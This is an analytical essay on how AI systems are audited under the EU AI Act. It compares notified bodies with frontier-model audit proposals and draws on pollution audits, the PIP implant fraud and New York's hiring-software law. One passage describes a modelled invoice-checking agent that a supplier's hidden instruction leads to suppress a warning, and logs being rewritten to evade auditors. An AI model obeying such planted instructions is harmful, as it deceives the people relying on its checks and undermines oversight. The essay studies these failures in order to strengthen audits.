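Someone worried mainly about the most capable AI may accept all of the industry's arguments and still think that notified bodies assess the wrong systems. Providers of general-purpose models do not need a notified body's approval to release them. These providers do have duties under the Act, with additional ones for models that pose systemic risks, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

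BSI wanted third-party assessment to become a core part of overseeing general-purpose AI, with notified bodies doing the technical work and the AI Office coordinating. The final law gives notified bodies a much narrower role, assessing high-risk systems that a company builds on its own model. An assessor in that role would check whether a biometric system identifies people accurately, while the AI Office would consider whether the underlying model could help a criminal attack a power grid.

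In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a separate system of private auditors for companies whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art. The auditors would use confidential information to verify the companies' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their practices against relevant standards. They would look into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it.

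The proposal grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

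Much of the paper deals with the weaknesses that critics find in notified bodies. It proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. It calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Findings would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held, since a change to a model can make an audit out of date within days.

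In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents the German testing companies, demanded compulsory tests of frontier models before release, carried out by authorities or by independent testing organisations with a public mandate. It then published a white paper with TÜV AI.Lab, the TÜV companies' joint AI venture. According to its web page, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the paper calls for independent tests, home-grown testing expertise and a binding international safety framework.

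*Frontier-KI*, a trade-press summary in *manage it*, explains that the tests would take place during development, before release and in operation. They would cover a model's abilities together with its safeguards and the conditions in which people use it. Where the model controls a factory or an energy supply, testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of that industry. The plan would also let Germany and Europe make their own assessments of models developed elsewhere.

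The two proposals differ mainly in how they would get companies to take part. The TÜV-Verband wants the law to require assessment before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues put more weight on incentives, such as insurance and audit requirements in public procurement, though they also want governments to approve the standards that auditors work to. Both groups have a stake in the outcome. The TÜV companies would gain a new market, and some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

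One reply is that a frontier audit would be little help when a camera misidentifies a football supporter or a hiring program rejects a job applicant because of her age. These people need someone to examine the particular system, including its data and error rates. Notified bodies also have legal powers that frontier auditors lack, since developers of frontier models mostly decide what outside evaluators see and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues fear that frontier auditing could also become a "checkbox exercise", so moving auditors to more dangerous systems would not by itself make their work more rigorous.

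### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on facts, but some of it is about priorities. No study will settle whether a wrongful arrest today deserves more attention than a possible catastrophe later.

Critics of the contract assume that payment biases findings. A researcher could test this by comparing auditors chosen and paid by the client with auditors assigned and paid by someone else. If their findings differ, the sensible response is to change who hires the auditor, not to abandon outside assessment. If they don't, the critics lose one of their main arguments but can still object to the standards.

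The industry assumes that assessors look deeply enough to find what the provider missed or concealed. Because the wording of Annex VII can't establish this, confirming it would take figures on how often assessors open the datasets, run their own tests and find serious faults, and on how many faults are found only after certification.

Everyone who wants more compulsory audits, whether of hiring software or frontier models, also assumes that audits change what companies do. After a critical report, the stadium's supplier might collect better images and retrain its system, or it might just hire someone to write better documentation.

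## What the record of third-party audits shows

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a certificate issued under the AI Act, so all the evidence on these factual disputes is indirect. It comes from pollution audits in India, a breast implant fraud, a small study of emotion recognition and a New York law on hiring software.

### Payment: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory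 more than three years running and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to check a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received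 35,000.

The colleges also took measurements that the auditors did not expect at plants under the old system. These auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for dust in boiler exhaust, and 73% of plants as just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

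Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of dust readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' measurements.

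About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. According to Duflo and colleagues, the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most reason to clean up. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. However, the original article found no statistically significant fall in air pollution.

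The researchers tested assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses as one package, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Critics of notified bodies therefore can't cite the experiment as proof that payment by the client alone corrupts auditors. Some of the measures would probably fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a lenient reputation would go on attracting clients despite the rechecks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began, which hints that they mattered. But the researchers had not randomised the introduction of the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump.

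Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. Plants can evidently keep paying for audits without choosing the auditor, which makes the reform easier to copy than one that needs public money.

Notified bodies have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, but they are mostly larger, with valuable reputations, and accreditation bodies inspect them, so selling reports for less than the cost of the work would be harder to hide. Their assessments are harder to recheck, though. A second person can measure dust again, while two honest assessors may disagree about whether a company's human oversight is adequate. An authority could still rerun a supplier's error-rate tests on the same images and compare the results.

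The AI Act does not solve the main problem, because Article 43 lets a provider using the Annex VII procedure choose any notified body. The rules on staff independence cover other business interests, not the fee. Article 34 is more promising because it requires notified bodies to give the notifying authority their files on request, including the provider's documentation. An authority could use these files to re-examine a random sample of assessments, much as the engineering colleges did, but the Act does not require it to.

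### Depth: the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, approved its quality system in 1997 and certified the design of its silicone implants in March 2004. The design file named a gel from the American supplier NuSil, but since October 2002 PIP had been filling many implants with an unapproved gel made of industrial silicone. TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach. French government inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010. Health authorities then advised women to have the implants removed, because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that PIP sold nearly a million faulty implants and that more than 18,000 women in France had theirs removed.

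TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP systematically hid the other gel and gave the auditors extensive false documentation, and that a notified body's job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. The criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of PIP's fraud, but this does not settle whether a careful auditor would have noticed it.

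Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required. *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that, under the medical-device directive of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and that national law determines when patients can claim damages.

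The dispute was then about what counts as evidence. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, sets out the facts. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not falsify its purchases from NuSil. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in their audits from November 2004, so they could have seen both figures. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had held that this mismatch was a warning sign and justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed PIP's staff, because they hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

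TÜV Rheinland objected that the comparison was difficult. An auditor would have had to separate the NuSil orders from those for many other materials, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. The company also argued that PIP's rupture rate had stayed close to other manufacturers' until late 2009. These arguments are reasonable for a modest shortfall in purchases, but much weaker for a year with no purchases.

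The French courts did not agree on how far the company's liability extends:

- In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold the company liable. It awarded each plaintiff €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).
- In May 2021 the Paris appeal court also found a failure of vigilance, but only from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stressed that the court had dismissed many of the claims.
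- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that the company had failed in its duty of vigilance. It overturned the compensation, because the Aix court had counted the consequences from April 2001, before the fraud began, and sent that part of the case to Lyon.

An AI supplier could deceive an assessor in a similar way by submitting one version of its model for testing and selling another. At the stadium, an assessor could catch this by comparing the installed file with the certified one. This is easier than analysing silicone because two copies of the same file match exactly. An assessor could also make checks like the one TÜV missed. For example, if the supplier claimed to have trained its system on two million licensed photographs, the assessor could ask for the invoices.

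Annex VII of the AI Act gives assessors more explicit powers to test than the old device directive did, so a notified body could hardly argue that its job was only to verify procedures. But the annex does not require periodic audits to be unannounced. The Medical Device Regulation, which legislators adopted after the PIP scandal, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. A maker of diagnostic AI can therefore expect a surprise visit, while the stadium's supplier may always have advance notice.

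### What testing adds to documents

Documents written in good faith can also mislead an assessor. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue of questions and criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess an emotion recognition system. The system came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The original software was no longer under development, so the researchers rebuilt it and then tried to make it meet the catalogue's requirements.

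The rebuilt system chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. The existing documentation reported accuracy of this kind. In further tests, the system's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system was undependable. A more cautious reading is that its confidence scores were badly calibrated, since it was right about twice as often as they implied. That would matter a great deal to anyone using the scores to decide when a human should step in.

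The training images also had no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked whether the system worked equally well across these groups. The researchers estimated these characteristics with another program and found that white faces dominated. They then added images, simulated head coverings and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%, so the new system may be somewhat overconfident.

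The developers judged that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, although it was right for only 46% of people over 70. They had found no more images of older people and reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be acceptable for an art project, but it shows how easily developers who assess their own work can excuse a known weakness. An outside assessor might have asked for a restriction on the system's use.

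The study covered one very small system, and the assessors had full access to its code and data. They examined only two of the catalogue's six areas, leaving out security and data protection, among others. Their result has no legal force, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not a conformity assessment under the Act. The study supports testing but offers little evidence about who should do it. A notified body that looks only at a plausible accuracy figure might see no reason to run its own tests.

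### Who audits and what evidence they see

PIP's auditors came from a separate company but depended on what PIP let them see. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose to grade such things separately. Their scheme is for audits of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and it gives each audit three scores from 0 to 3:

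- **Who controls the auditor.** Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same organisation 1, an outside firm that the audited company pays 2, and an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays 3.
- **Shared technology.** An auditor who uses an AI tool built on the same model as the audited system scores 0, because both are likely to overlook the same faults. Unrelated tools, or checks that don't rely on machine learning, score higher.
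- **Evidence.** The system's own account of what it did scores 0 and ordinary logs under the provider's control score 1. Records that nobody can alter afterwards without detection score 2, and records that the provider could not have fabricated in the first place score 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor who relies on the system's own account gets 0, even if appointed by a regulator, because independence doesn't help if the account is false.

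Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with an AI agent that checks invoices. In their model, a regulator's auditor with unrelated technology but only ordinary logs catches and reports 86% of the cases in which a supplier's hidden instruction made the agent suppress a warning. It catches none of the cases in which the agent's operator rewrote the log. An internal team with equally good technology and records that can't be forged catches and reports 52% of the hidden-instruction cases and 60% of the rewritten-log cases. These percentages deserve less weight than the argument because they follow from assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found, rather than from measurements of real audits.

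The paper gives notified bodies the top score for who controls the auditor. That looks too generous, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and the paper's definition gives that arrangement a 2. On evidence, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require that tampering be detectable. An assessor who wants to know how often the stadium's stewards overruled the software may have to trust logs that the supplier could have edited.

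In the PIP case, the NuSil purchase records were genuine and the auditors only had to compare them with production, so better records would not have been enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an authentic record can still be incomplete, and ask auditors to state what each important record covers and leaves out.

### Conduct: New York's hiring law

Plant operators in Gujarat had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. New York City required audits of hiring software but put much less pressure behind them.

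New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, unless doing so breaches other discrimination laws. Fines run from a few hundred dollars to $1,500 per violation.

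Early compliance looked very low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required information. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not have used such software, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human decisions, which each employer judges for itself. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, which is the uncertainty the study's title refers to.

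Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law defined both the tools and the "independent auditor" so vaguely that companies had to interpret it themselves, and did so in ways that failed to protect applicants. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the city's definition of independence covers only who the auditor is, not the technology or evidence behind the audit.

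A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, suggests that enforcement was weak as well. The city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. The department also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's telephone hotline, which misdirected most of them.

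None of this shows whether a bias audit makes hiring software fairer. That would require comparing the same tools before and after an audit, and too few employers published results to do so. The New York record is better evidence about enforcement, since it shows that a duty to commission an audit achieves little if companies can decide privately that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks.

The AI Act requires more of hiring software than the New York law does, but it involves fewer outsiders. A provider that breaches the Act's requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but it assesses its own system and does not have to publish the assessment. Article 6 also lets a provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, much as New York's employers can decide that their tool is outside the law. The European exception is narrower, because the provider must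 document its reasoning and can't use it for software that profiles people, as programs that rank job applicants usually do.

Employers that use a high-risk system to help make decisions about applicants must tell them so, and anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. New York also relied on notices and complaints, but there were few of either. Enforcement will therefore depend largely on whether the European authorities inspect hiring software on their own initiative.
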